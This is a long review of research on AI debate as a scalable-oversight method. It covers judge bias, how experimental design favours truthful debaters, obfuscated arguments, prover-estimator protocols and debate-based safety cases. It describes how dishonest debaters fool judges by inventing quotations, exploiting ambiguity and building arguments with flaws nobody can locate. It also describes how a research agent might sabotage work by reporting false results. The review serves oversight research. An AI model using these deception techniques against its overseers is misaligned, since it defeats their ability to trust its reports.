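Suppose the margin *m* is 2 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. The judge then accepts 88% of correct solutions and 27% of wrong ones. Now suppose some feature of harsh criticism sways the judge but has nothing to do with the mathematics, and the critic learns to use it in every debate, lowering *m* by 3 each time. A correct solution then has a margin of −1 and wins only 27% of the time, while a wrong one has a margin of −4 and wins about 2% of the time.

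The critic now beats most correct solutions, so the judge's verdicts are unreliable. Yet a correct solution still earns 25 points more than a wrong one, so the proposer can keep learning to solve problems. This training signal is weaker than before, when the difference was 61 points, and it would almost vanish if the bias grew much larger. A developer might tolerate such a bias for a while if they wanted only better solutions, but not if they relied on the verdicts, for instance to decide whether a particular piece of work was safe to use.

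The larger the correct solution's lead, the more bias a protocol can withstand. In the example, the correct solution wins more often than not as long as the bias is below 2. On a harder question, where the judge can barely follow the correct argument, the lead might be 0.5, and a much smaller bias would be enough to make the incorrect solution win more often. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that debaters might find a "bug" in a human judge, and proposed measuring how far a judge can depart from the ideal before the winner changes.

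In an ordinary debate between two assigned answers, a judge's bias would cancel out if both sides could exploit it equally. It does harm when it favours one role, as with the critic, or when it helps false answers more than true ones. For example, a judge who likes simple explanations will favour the side with the simpler one, and a debater defending a false answer can make one up.

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors in the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win. Random errors tend to average out over repeated verdicts, which is why the DeepMind researchers used eight verdicts, but systematic errors do not. Voudouris and colleagues, like some other theorists, recommend diverse juries as a remedy.

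Well-chosen rewards may not prevent these problems either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe misaligned incentives in a related game they trained with reinforcement learning, even though they had carefully matched its rewards to the theory.

Replacing the model judge with a person would not remove the biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) pitted a debater who exploited a bias against one who didn't, with human judges. The exploiting debater won 121 of 196 verdicts (62%), and only 30% of the judges could identify that debater afterwards. One judge chose the debater who was exploiting wordiness, citing its point about a colonel's baggy suit with large pockets. Eight judges based their decisions on inconsistencies, and only two of them chose the exploiting debater. Eight judges are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects against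 bias, but researchers could teach judges to do it and test whether it helps.

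## What the designs build in for the truthful side

Judge accuracy depends on an experiment's design as well as on the arguments. Researchers decide which questions to ask, which wrong answer to offer, what evidence the arguers can show and who argues. Many of these choices make the truth easier to defend, and a few make it harder. If the truth's advantage comes from something real supervisors couldn't arrange, the accuracy figures overstate how well debate would work for them.

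The table compares the 2023 human debates with the two large 2024 experiments on language models. The last column shows whether any of the three teams varied each feature.

| Feature | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | Likely effect | Varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked quotations | Yes | Yes | Three of nine tasks | Helps truth | Yes |
| Only questions on which unhurried readers agreed | Yes | Yes | QuALITY only | Helps truth | No |
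| Exactly one of two answers correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly helps truth | No |
| Arguers with honesty training | GPT-4 sessions only | Yes | Yes | Helps truth | Indirectly |
| Equally skilled debaters | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Protects truth from a stronger liar | Yes |
| Consultant gets as many words as two debaters | Yes | Yes | No | Makes the protocols comparable | Yes |
| Simultaneous turns | Openings only | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes |
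| Most tempting wrong answer | Yes | Yes | QuALITY only | Helps falsehood | No |
| Short speeches | 750 characters | 150 words | 150 words | Can help falsehood | Yes |

### Checked quotations

Khan and colleagues measured what quotations contribute by running debates and consultancies in which the experts could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played the experts, with best-of-16 selection, and also judged. In both protocols, the judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. The researchers explain that experts defending a wrong answer can lie more easily when they don't have to quote, and that any prose of their own makes them more persuasive. The main experiments kept both quotations and arguments because people find the combination more natural to read.

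An invented story shows how a liar benefits when no one checks their claims: "Ines sold the boat on Monday. Her brother had drowned on Sunday." The judge can't read the story and must decide why Ines sold the boat. The correct answer is that she was grieving, and the wrong one is that she needed money.

If software checks quotations, the honest debater quotes the second sentence. The liar can quote only the first, and can add that people often sell boats when they are short of money. The judge will probably choose grief.

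Without the check, the liar can claim that the story reads, "The bank had given her until Tuesday to pay," and that the honest debater invented the brother. The honest debater will reply that the bank is the invention, and the judge can't tell who is right. The liar may even have the stronger case, because the invented sentence suggests a motive that fits the question, while the reader has to infer one from the real story.

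Checking stops a liar from adding to the story, but it takes an opponent to supply what the liar leaves out.

The comparison by Khan and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because removing quotations also removes evidence. The judge might have done worse with arguments alone even if nobody had lied more. Another of their tests comes closer, because it changed only the marks on the quotations in debates on 150 questions, for instance by relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified. With an early prompt, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. With a stricter prompt, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotations were marked unverified and low when the correct side's were.

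A judge who relies on the marks this much needs a reliable checker. Even an honest debater would lose the verified mark by getting a single word wrong.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from the comparison of quotations and arguments that the quotation tool improved accuracy more than the argumentation did. They doubt that people supervising a much more capable system would have such a tool. This is a serious concern, because the case for debate depends on refutation. But two opponents still choose the evidence in a quotations-only debate, so competition may have helped even there. Khan and colleagues' human judges relied on quotations too, and 81% of the 16 who answered a survey said they mostly used quotations to decide.

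### Questions with one clear answer

Khan and colleagues also chose questions that the story settles. They kept a question only if every reader with unlimited time had answered it correctly and called it answerable and unambiguous, and if the answer most readers chose was the one the question's writer intended. They also required that fewer than half of the readers with a time limit had answered correctly, and that the question needed a certain amount of context. For human judges, they used each story only once, which left 200 questions.

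When every unhurried reader agrees, the story almost certainly contains evidence that would convince the judge too. An honest debater can quote that evidence, while the liar has only weaker evidence to quote. The questions are also chosen so that hurried readers fail, but the debates are probably easier than this suggests, because those readers had little time to find the right passage and a debater can find it for the judge.

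Without such a filter, ambiguity can decide a debate, as it did in half of the misjudged TruthfulQA debates that Kenton and colleagues examined. They did remove one subject, business ethics, from their MMLU questions because it lacked clearly correct answers.

Filtering doesn't remove every doubtful question. In the human experiment, debaters who had read the story rated the official answer as totally ambiguous 10% of the time and as more wrong than right 3% of the time. Michael and colleagues found a faulty question or answer in 13% of the debates that judges got wrong. None of the three teams compared filtered and unfiltered questions from the same source, so the size of the filter's effect is unknown.

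All three experiments also guaranteed that exactly one of the two answers was correct, which makes refutation more powerful. Suppose a judge gives each answer a 50% chance of being right, and the honest debater then proves the opponent's answer wrong. With the guarantee, the judge can be certain that the honest debater's answer is right. If each answer could instead be right or wrong independently of the other, the judge would still give the honest debater's answer only a 50% chance.

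The guarantee can help a liar in the same way, since a liar who discredits the true answer wins by elimination. It therefore favours the truth only if false answers are easier to refute than true ones. It also ensures that every debate has a truthful side, whereas in the 2026 coding debates both solutions could be wrong.

Judges knew about the guarantee. Michael and colleagues explained to everyone how the questions were produced, and ranked judges by how well their probabilities matched the answer key. They acknowledge that debates under these rules are ultimately about what the question's writer had in mind, including any mistakes the writer might have made. A judge could therefore sometimes do well by asking which answer the writer intended, without settling the dispute between the debaters. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, model judges had to choose A or B, and human judges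 could not give both answers 50%. These rules suit a question with one right answer, but they don't let a judge report that both answers seem wrong.

### Models that argue badly for falsehoods

Most of the language models in these experiments had been trained with RLHF, which developers use partly to make chat models honest. Models trained this way can be bad at arguing for false answers. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when defending a wrong answer, even when explicitly told not to. They call this a self-defeating bias.

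Concessions raise accuracy without showing that the judge can weigh competing arguments. Suppose the dishonest debater concedes in a share *c* of debates, the judge always gets those right, and the judge is right in a share *a* of the others. Then

accuracy = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

If the dishonest debater concedes 20% of debates (*c*) and the judge is right in 70% of the contested ones (*a*), overall accuracy is 76%. If the dishonest debater always concedes, accuracy is 100%, however poor the judge is. Such a protocol would be useless for a model that didn't already know which answer was right.

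When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest debater its own prompt, with tips on deception, judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. This is one reason they gave both debaters the same prompt and chose prompts by how often debaters won instead of by judge accuracy. They also had each debater restate which answer it was defending before it began, which reduced concessions.

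A small change to the wording of the consultant's prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. In a debate, an increase of that size would raise an accuracy of 76% by less than one percentage point, so open concessions at this rate would explain little of debate's success. A model that argues less well than it could for a false answer is a bigger problem, because researchers can't simply count the affected debates.

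Best-of-16 selection probably made up for some of this weakness by discarding the worst arguments. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of the 16 candidates varied much more for wrong answers than for correct ones, which suggests many arguments for wrong answers were poor.

The prompts also differed between protocols. Khan and colleagues told consultants that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". They gave the same advice to debaters who took questions from the judge, but not to debaters in fixed debates. So in the comparison between fixed debates and fixed consultancies, only the consultants had explicit permission to be less than honest. This probably made little difference, since human judges were equally accurate in both kinds of debate, and debate also beat consultancy when both prompts included the advice.

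Researchers could remove the effect of honesty training by using "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or to refuse harmful requests. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both suggest this, but neither team tried it. The human experiment offers an indirect comparison, since people have not had honesty training of this kind. They deceived judges about three times as often as GPT-4 did, but they were also better at using evidence.

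Michael and colleagues warn that if researchers train debaters only from models that are already helpful and honest, the training may never produce the most effective dishonest strategies. Honest debaters would then have no practice answering those strategies if a more capable model discovered them. Training to win can also make models less willing to concede, as happened with the critics in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment.

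### Equal skill, length and timing

Using two copies of the same model prevents a skilled liar from beating a weaker honest debater. In the tournament by Khan and colleagues, the correct side had an advantage of about 200 Elo points when GPT-4-Turbo debated itself, but GPT-4-Turbo's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo in one pairing was about 260 points. If the weaker model defended the truth against the stronger one and still had the 200-point advantage, it would be about 60 points behind and would win only about 41% of the time.

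That figure is rough and probably overstates the honest side's advantage, because weaker debaters gained less from defending the correct answer. Still, it shows that a difference in skill between two models from the same period could outweigh that advantage.

Michael and colleagues discuss a similar problem in adversarial trials, where critics point out that outcomes depend on the lawyers' skill and that American prosecutors often have more resources than the defence. Two copies of one model have the same general ability and can have the same resources. One may still argue its assigned side better than the other, because honesty training can make a model much better at defending truths than falsehoods.

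Equal length limits prevent a debater from exploiting model judges' preference for longer arguments. But they also give debate twice as much text as consultancy, which has only one speaker. Unlike the other two teams, Kenton and colleagues gave debaters and consultants the same limit of 150 words per turn, so part of the advantage they found for debate may come from the extra text.

Khan and colleagues ran their early trials with human judges before doubling the consultant's limit. Debate was more accurate than consultancy in every trial that included both, before and after the change. Extra text therefore doesn't seem to explain debate's advantage with human judges, although it could matter more for model judges.

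The timing of speeches seems to matter least, since Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between simultaneous and alternating speeches. This may be because their model debaters made little use of the chance to reply.

### What makes the truth harder to defend

Some features of the experiments work against the honest side. Each QuALITY question has three wrong answers, and in all three experiments the honest debater had to beat the one that readers had found most tempting. Kenton and colleagues picked the wrong answer at random on most of their other multiple-choice tasks, which may have made those debates easier for the honest side.

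A tempting wrong answer also makes language models less likely to concede. Khan and colleagues explain that a long story usually contains passages that seem to support a wrong answer, so the model has something to cite. They had more trouble with MMLU, where a debater might have to write a convincing proof of a false result. Models often gave up or pointed out the errors in their own arguments, and changing the prompt didn't solve the problem. Replacing the tempting answer with an obviously wrong one could therefore raise accuracy just because the dishonest debater had stopped trying.

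Honest debaters also overlooked evidence in many of the debates they lost, so on this point the experiments may underestimate debate.

Quotations help the honest side overall, but relying on short ones can also hurt it. In 26% of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues examined, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Suppose the story of Ines were a novel that showed her grief only through small changes in her behaviour over 200 pages. The honest debater would have no single sentence to quote as proof, but the liar might find a line about an unpaid bill.

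Kenton and colleagues found that when they asked model debaters for "quotes", the models tended to pick out characters' speech rather than the passages that best supported their answer. In articles with no speaking characters, they sometimes found nothing. The researchers solved this by asking for a "passage" instead.

Limits on speech length affect both debaters, but they help the liar when a false claim takes one sentence and its refutation takes a paragraph. In one human trial, Khan and colleagues compared debates with arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words. Accuracy in fixed debates varied little across all the trials, so length doesn't seem to have had a large effect. But a few short quotations are often enough to settle a question about a story, while a flaw in a long proof may take much more space to explain.

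These handicaps don't simply cancel out the advantages. Both could change with more capable debaters, who would probably find more evidence but also lie better.

### What real supervisors could copy

The easiest features to copy are those that treat both debaters alike, because they don't require knowing the correct answer. A developer can use two copies of a model, give them the same instructions and length limits, and have them write at the same time.

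Supervisors could also check quotations wherever they have a trusted copy of the source. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on verifiable evidence like this, and suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Debates about code could use the results of running the program. But a model may have no source to cite for knowledge that comes from patterns in its training data.

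Verifying quotations is also less useful outside fiction. An accurate quotation from a story is reliable evidence of what happened in it, because a story can't be wrong about its own events. But a journal article or web page can be wrong even if software confirms that it was quoted accurately. The judge would still have to decide how far to trust the source, perhaps with arguments from both debaters about its reliability.

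Supervisors can partly reproduce the guarantee of one correct answer by asking about a single claim. A program either meets a precise specification or doesn't, so one debater can argue that it does and the other that it doesn't. This works only if the specification is clear. If the supervisor is choosing between two proposed programs, both may be faulty, and the supervisor would need a separate verdict on each.

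The question filter is much harder to copy. Researchers could select clear questions because several people had read the whole story with no time limit and agreed on the answer. If supervisors had people who could do the same for an AI system's work, they would have little need for debate. Without such people, they could set aside debates that left the judge unsure, which raised accuracy for the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study. But those judges saw only questions that had passed the filter, and a judge may be confidently wrong about an ambiguous question.

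Supervisors shouldn't count on the reluctance of today's chat models to defend falsehoods. They could start with an honest model, but they would be using debate partly in case its honesty training had failed, and then the model might not concede when it was wrong.

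## From questions with an answer key to open-ended questions

Researchers scored nearly all the judges described so far against an answer key, but supervisors most need help with tasks that have no key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives as examples summarising long documents or the record of a coding agent's work, open-ended research, and trade-offs between values. These tasks differ from a multiple-choice question about a story in more than one way, and debate may handle some of the differences better than others.

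### Four ways a question can be open-ended

Some questions don't come with a list of answers to choose from. If a company asks for a plan to move its customer records to a new database, there are many possible plans, and the two that debaters propose may both be bad. In the closest experiments, models wrote their own programs, puzzle solutions and mathematics, but a test or a correct final answer still determined whether each attempt was right. A database plan can be good in some respects and bad in others.

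The evidence may also lie outside any single text. For example, the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn is scattered across studies in many journals, and a debater can always bring up another one. Rahman and colleagues came close to this situation with debaters who cited web pages about COVID-19, and so did Carro and colleagues, whose debaters had no documents. Both teams still chose claims they considered settled.

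Sometimes the reasoning is too long for the judge to follow. For example, a reviewer deciding whether a large change to a program is safe may have to trace how hundreds of functions affect one another. The logic and mathematics experiments tested short versions of this problem. Debates about physics, held in 2019 and 2020, tested it more directly.

Finally, people may disagree about what would make an answer correct, for example when a hospital must choose between buying a scanner and hiring nurses. The 2025 experiments on moral dilemmas come closest to testing such questions, but they could measure only which side persuaded the judge.

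### A flaw that neither side can find

In 2019, a team at OpenAI had people debate problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short questions that need little mathematics but confuse most readers. In one problem, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*, the team wanted rules under which judges would choose the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Whenever the dishonest side found a way around the rules, the team changed them.

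In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team therefore made debaters split their case into short claims and argue about one objection at a time until the judge had only one narrow dispute to settle, as in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example.

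Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, one argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement increases under the first meaning, but water would spill only if it increased under the second. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one chose the meaning that supported that step.

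The team's remedy was to let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim has since come under attack, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. Consistent answers show which claim is false, and the honest debater can show any inconsistent ones to the judge. Copying a language model only requires deleting the later messages. For people, the researchers devised substitutes, such as questioning a teammate who has seen only the early part of the debate.

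In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that even with cross-examination, dishonest debaters can often construct obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can find.

Barnes had encountered an early case while arguing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction both jets must travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one jet would go farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

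An honest debater can therefore know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. A conclusion that implies perpetual motion is false, whatever argument led to it. Barnes and Christiano give a simpler example with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but saying which one, and then repeating this for ever smaller ranges, would amount to factoring the number.

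Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge why factoring is so much harder than testing. In physics, an expert may distrust an argument only because years of solving similar problems make it feel wrong, and that experience is hard to pass on to a judge.

Cross-examination exposes debaters who are concealing something or changing their story. It fails here because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so every copy of that debater can consistently and sincerely say that the step in question is probably right.

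Constructing such an argument takes only a simple recipe. To defend a false statement *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that seems about equally likely to be true or false, then asserts two things:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Because *F* is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether *A* is true. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, which gives four assertions, then eight, and after seven rounds 128, of which one is false. An honest opponent who has to guess in every round which half contains the error will reach it with probability (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%.

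Checking steps at random does little better. If an argument has 100 steps that look equally sound and one is wrong, a judge who checks one step catches the error 1% of the time, and a judge who checks 50 catches it half the time. Finding one correct step is also almost no evidence that the whole argument is sound. A judge who was 50% confident in the argument before the check should raise that only to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%.

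Judges can't reject an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about individual claims to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

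Their evidence shows that people can find this strategy, but not how often it would succeed. The researchers believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had studied, and published a few as examples. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The strategy's value was less clear in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters already had many easier tricks.

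Obfuscation also relies on the conclusion failing if any single step is wrong. If 20 of the 100 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, checking ten steps at random would find at least one wrong step about 90% of the time.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by requiring one debater to write out the full argument, down to steps that a person could check. The opponent points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. A debater who claimed that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which would take far too long. If an argument is short enough to write out, an honest opponent has time to read it all and find any bad step.

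The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider problems that a person could settle by checking a written argument of polynomial length. They prove that the honest side can win using polynomial computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the argument.

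One of their examples is a review of the research on caffeine and learning. A model follows a written plan that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Since people may disagree about what counts as a flaw, the model gives a probability, such as a 75% chance that a human rater would see a clear flaw in a certain study. If the opponent disputes this, human raters examine that study. The model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

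For judgments like these, the proof assumes that small errors do not add up to a large one. If the probabilities of all the human judgments change by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer changes by at most *Kδ*. The number of judgments needed grows with *K*². Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 separate judgments all come out "yes". If the chance of each "yes" falls from 100% to 99%, the conclusion's probability falls from 100% to 37%, so *K* is at least 63. It would then need about 4,000 times as many judgments as a conclusion with a *K* of 1. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply millions of human judgments, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

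The requirement to write everything out excludes much of what experts know. A doctor may recognise an illness from experience with thousands of patients but be unable to justify the diagnosis in steps a layperson could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and they leave open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions.

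They used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check a version of the theorem for uncertain human judgments, but did not test the protocol on language models. Google DeepMind's debate training in 2026 did not test the theorem either, because its judge ruled on the final answer instead of on one disputed step.

### Putting a probability on every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, allow arguments that are too long to write out in full. The honest opponent no longer has to find the flaw and only has to say how likely each step is to be wrong. A debate between Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator, goes as follows:

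1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then names a few subclaims that together settle the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the original claim.
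4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average and Bob loses it. If it differs in the opposite direction, she loses and he gains.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, with larger rewards each time.
6. When they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge, Alice wins or loses according to the gap between that person's verdict and Bob's probability.

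Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with 100 steps. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being right and the whole argument no chance. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing on average by betting against them in step 4 of the protocol. If she bets that 99% is too low for some step, she gains 0.01 when the step is right and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. Her expected gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0, so Bob can defeat the argument without finding the flaw.

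But Bob could say the same about a true argument in which all 100 steps are necessary. An honest Alice would know that every step was right, but proving it for any one of them would earn her only 0.01. The protocol therefore needs a condition called stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*. The lower *ρ* is, the more stable the argument. For 100 necessary steps, *ρ* is 100.

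Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them do. Removing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. To deny the claim completely, Bob would have to give the favourable studies an average 25% chance of being wrong. An honest Alice could then gain about 0.25 by having one of them checked, 25 times what she could gain in the previous example.

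The researchers prove that if Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can earn at least a certain reward by being honest, whatever Bob does. They also prove that if she is often wrong, Bob can keep her average reward below that level with somewhat more computing power, even if her arguments are obfuscated. Together, these results mean that Alice's best strategy is to answer almost all questions correctly, provided she commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds a good response. The results don't guarantee that the judge is right in every debate.

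Stability also affects how quickly a model could learn. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates when *ρ* is 4 and a million when *ρ* is 100. If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them. Rejecting them is safer than accepting false arguments, but it rules out many mathematical proofs, in which one wrong step invalidates the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical claims and using their protocol for less exact evidence.

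It isn't clear that training would produce a good Bob. The proof constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. The limit on his size also rises steeply with *q*, the number of subclaims per round. It contains the factor *q* × 2³^*q*^, which is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. A real argument with 100 steps would therefore need several rounds.

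An early version of the theory defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the researchers published a correction in a July 2026 revision. They leave experiments with language models to future work.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate a judge could read and still always reach the right verdict. They measure this in bits and call the minimum the debate query complexity. For a computation with *s* elementary logical operations, it is at most

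log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

One debater writes down the result of every operation in a computation, and the other gives the address of one that is wrong. For a million operations, the judge reads about 20 bits for the address and three more for the disputed result and its two inputs. The judge therefore reads about 23 bits for a million operations and about 33 for a billion. More generally, for any problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

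This is a mathematical result about all-powerful debaters, so it assumes away the problem of obfuscation. Seven bits could identify the wrong step among 100, but if neither debater knows which step is wrong, nobody can supply those bits. The number of bits also doesn't translate directly into time. Checking one logical operation takes a moment, but deciding whether a study has a serious flaw could take an expert all afternoon.

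In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether the judge needs a second debater. They object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They prove that a judge can verify the work of a single untrusted model with a limited number of checks, provided the result of the computation stays the same when a small share of the human judgments behind it are wrong. For example, if a result can be wrong only when more than 5% of those judgments are wrong, 60 random checks of a wrong result will find a bad judgment about 95% of the time. The full protocol also has to stop the model from changing its answers after the judge reveals which ones will be checked.

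Chen and colleagues think such robustness is reasonable to expect, since people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every judgment being right isn't worth much. Researchers could also create it by asking several people the same question and taking the majority's answer, but this wouldn't help if everyone shared a misconception. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-model protocol can work in general for conclusions that depend on every judgment. Prover-estimator debate also has trouble with these conclusions, so adding an opponent doesn't remove the difficulty.

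### When the right answer depends on the user

Even a perfect method for finding flaws needs a clear question. Michael and colleagues point out that the best answer to a real user's question depends on that user's aims, not on what a question writer had in mind. Suppose someone asks which of two summaries of an accident report is better. An engineer who has to fix the fault needs the technical cause, while a manager considering a recall needs to know how many customers the fault affects. Two honest debaters could defend different summaries and each be right for one of these readers.

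The physics team had a mild form of this problem. While preparing dishonest arguments, they sometimes found that a question was underspecified and had a reasonable case for another answer, so they looked for questions with only one reasonable answer. For the remaining ambiguities, they added a "question-definer", a person who explained what a question meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer. In real use, the user could take this role. However, users often discover what they want only after seeing the options, and a debater could influence what they decide.

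The physics team also found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way and then made individually true claims about the parts. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they only attacked this breakdown than when they presented their own. The team therefore had both sides make a case for their own answer, and let them debate which answer a round's claims supported when taken together.

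In physics, someone who understands the problem can explain why a framing is wrong. The hospital's choice is harder, because one debater may compare lives saved per pound and another may prioritise the patients who have waited longest. Debate could expose false figures in either case and bring up considerations that one side left out, but the judge would still have to decide how much each one matters.

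The theoretical work takes human judgment on this decision as given. In doubly-efficient debate, if 60% of raters would choose the scanner, the debater's correct answer is 60%. This makes the question well defined, but the answer measures what raters prefer, and they may lack information or share a prejudice.

### Measuring success without an answer key

Researchers can test debate on some open-ended questions by waiting for the answer. Judges could predict whether a drug trial will succeed or a research result will hold up, and researchers could score the predictions later. The delay makes this a poor source of feedback for training. Chance also affects the outcomes, so comparisons need many questions. If judges are right 60% of the time under one protocol and 70% under another, researchers would need about 350 questions for each protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.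 Many important questions never resolve, because they compare plans and nobody finds out what would have happened under the rejected one.

A panel of experts with plenty of time can provide an answer sooner, much as unhurried readers did for QuALITY. But experts are more likely to disagree or be wrong about difficult questions, and their mistakes make good protocols look more alike. Suppose there are two possible answers, the judge is right with probability *a*, the panel is right with probability *e*, and their errors are independent. They will agree with probability

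*ae* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*).

If the panel is right 80% of the time, a judge with 90% accuracy will agree with it 74% of the time, and a judge with 80% accuracy will agree with it 68% of the time. A real difference of ten points shrinks to six. If the judge and the panel share a bias, the judge will look better than it is. Panels also can't grade work that no expert understands.

Researchers could instead plant errors in work they trust and see whether debate helps the judge find them. They would know where each planted error was without needing an answer key for the whole task. Kenton and colleagues did something similar with their logic puzzles. But planted errors may be easier to find than errors a capable model makes or hides, and the original work may contain errors the researchers missed.

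Planting could be especially useful for studying obfuscation. Researchers could construct an argument with one false step, using statements whose truth they knew but the debaters didn't. They could then measure how often honest debaters found the false step, and whether judges treated the argument differently from a sound one of the same length. Barnes and Christiano's examples don't include these measurements.

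Consistency is easier to test. Researchers can reword a question, swap the debaters' sides or hold the debate again, and compare the verdicts. If two verdicts on the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so if pairs of verdicts conflict on 20% of questions, at least 10% of all the verdicts must be wrong. The actual error rate could be much higher, because a judge who always favours the answer that sounds more expert can be perfectly consistent and still often wrong.

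In prover-estimator debate, the rewards could provide some evidence of whether training has succeeded. The theorem gives the average reward an honest Alice should earn, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using it as a check. This works only if the human judgments at the end are reliable and Bob is close to the best possible opponent, because a dishonest Alice could earn just as much against a weak Bob.

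### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company uses debate to train the system to be honest and continues the training while the system is in use.

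Their argument has four main claims. The system must have become good at debate, and being good at debate must make it mostly honest. It must not become much less honest during use, and the setting must tolerate some errors.

To support the claim about skill, developers would need evidence that training had not missed much stronger strategies. Win rates alone can't provide this, because two evenly matched models can both fail to find the same effective lie or refutation. Testers could look for strategies that beat the trained model, though they might also miss what a more capable model would find.

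Open-ended questions matter most for the link between winning and honesty. Experiments can show that truthful arguments win on questions with an answer key, but a research agent will also choose which experiments to run and interpret ambiguous results. Developers would need to know how often judges are right about this work, how often obfuscated arguments arise in it, and whether its conclusions are stable enough for the theorems to apply. Planted errors and expert panels could provide some of this evidence before deployment.

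Once a system was in use, developers could review past decisions after the results were known and repeat some debates to test for consistency. Slow feedback is a particular problem here, because a system could do a lot of damage before anyone learned that its earlier reports were false.

The number of tolerable errors depends on what one error can do. A system that is honest in 99% of 1,000 reports still writes ten dishonest ones. If those are random mistakes about minor experiments, other researchers may catch them in time. If the system can choose when to lie, all ten could concern the safety of its successor. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so developers would also need to limit what the system could do with a single undetected lie.

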